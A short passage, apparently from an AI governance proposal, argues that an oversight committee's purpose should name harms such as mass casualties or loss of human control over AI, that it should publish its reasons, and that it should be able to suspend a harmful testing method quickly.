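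A better purpose would name the harms to prevent, such as mass casualties or the loss of human control over AI, without prescribing a particular test. The committee should publish its reasons for each decision so that the trust can replace members who approve everything. It should also be able to suspend a harmful method immediately and justify the decision within 30 days, because six months' notice would be too slow if a required test were leaking dangerous information.
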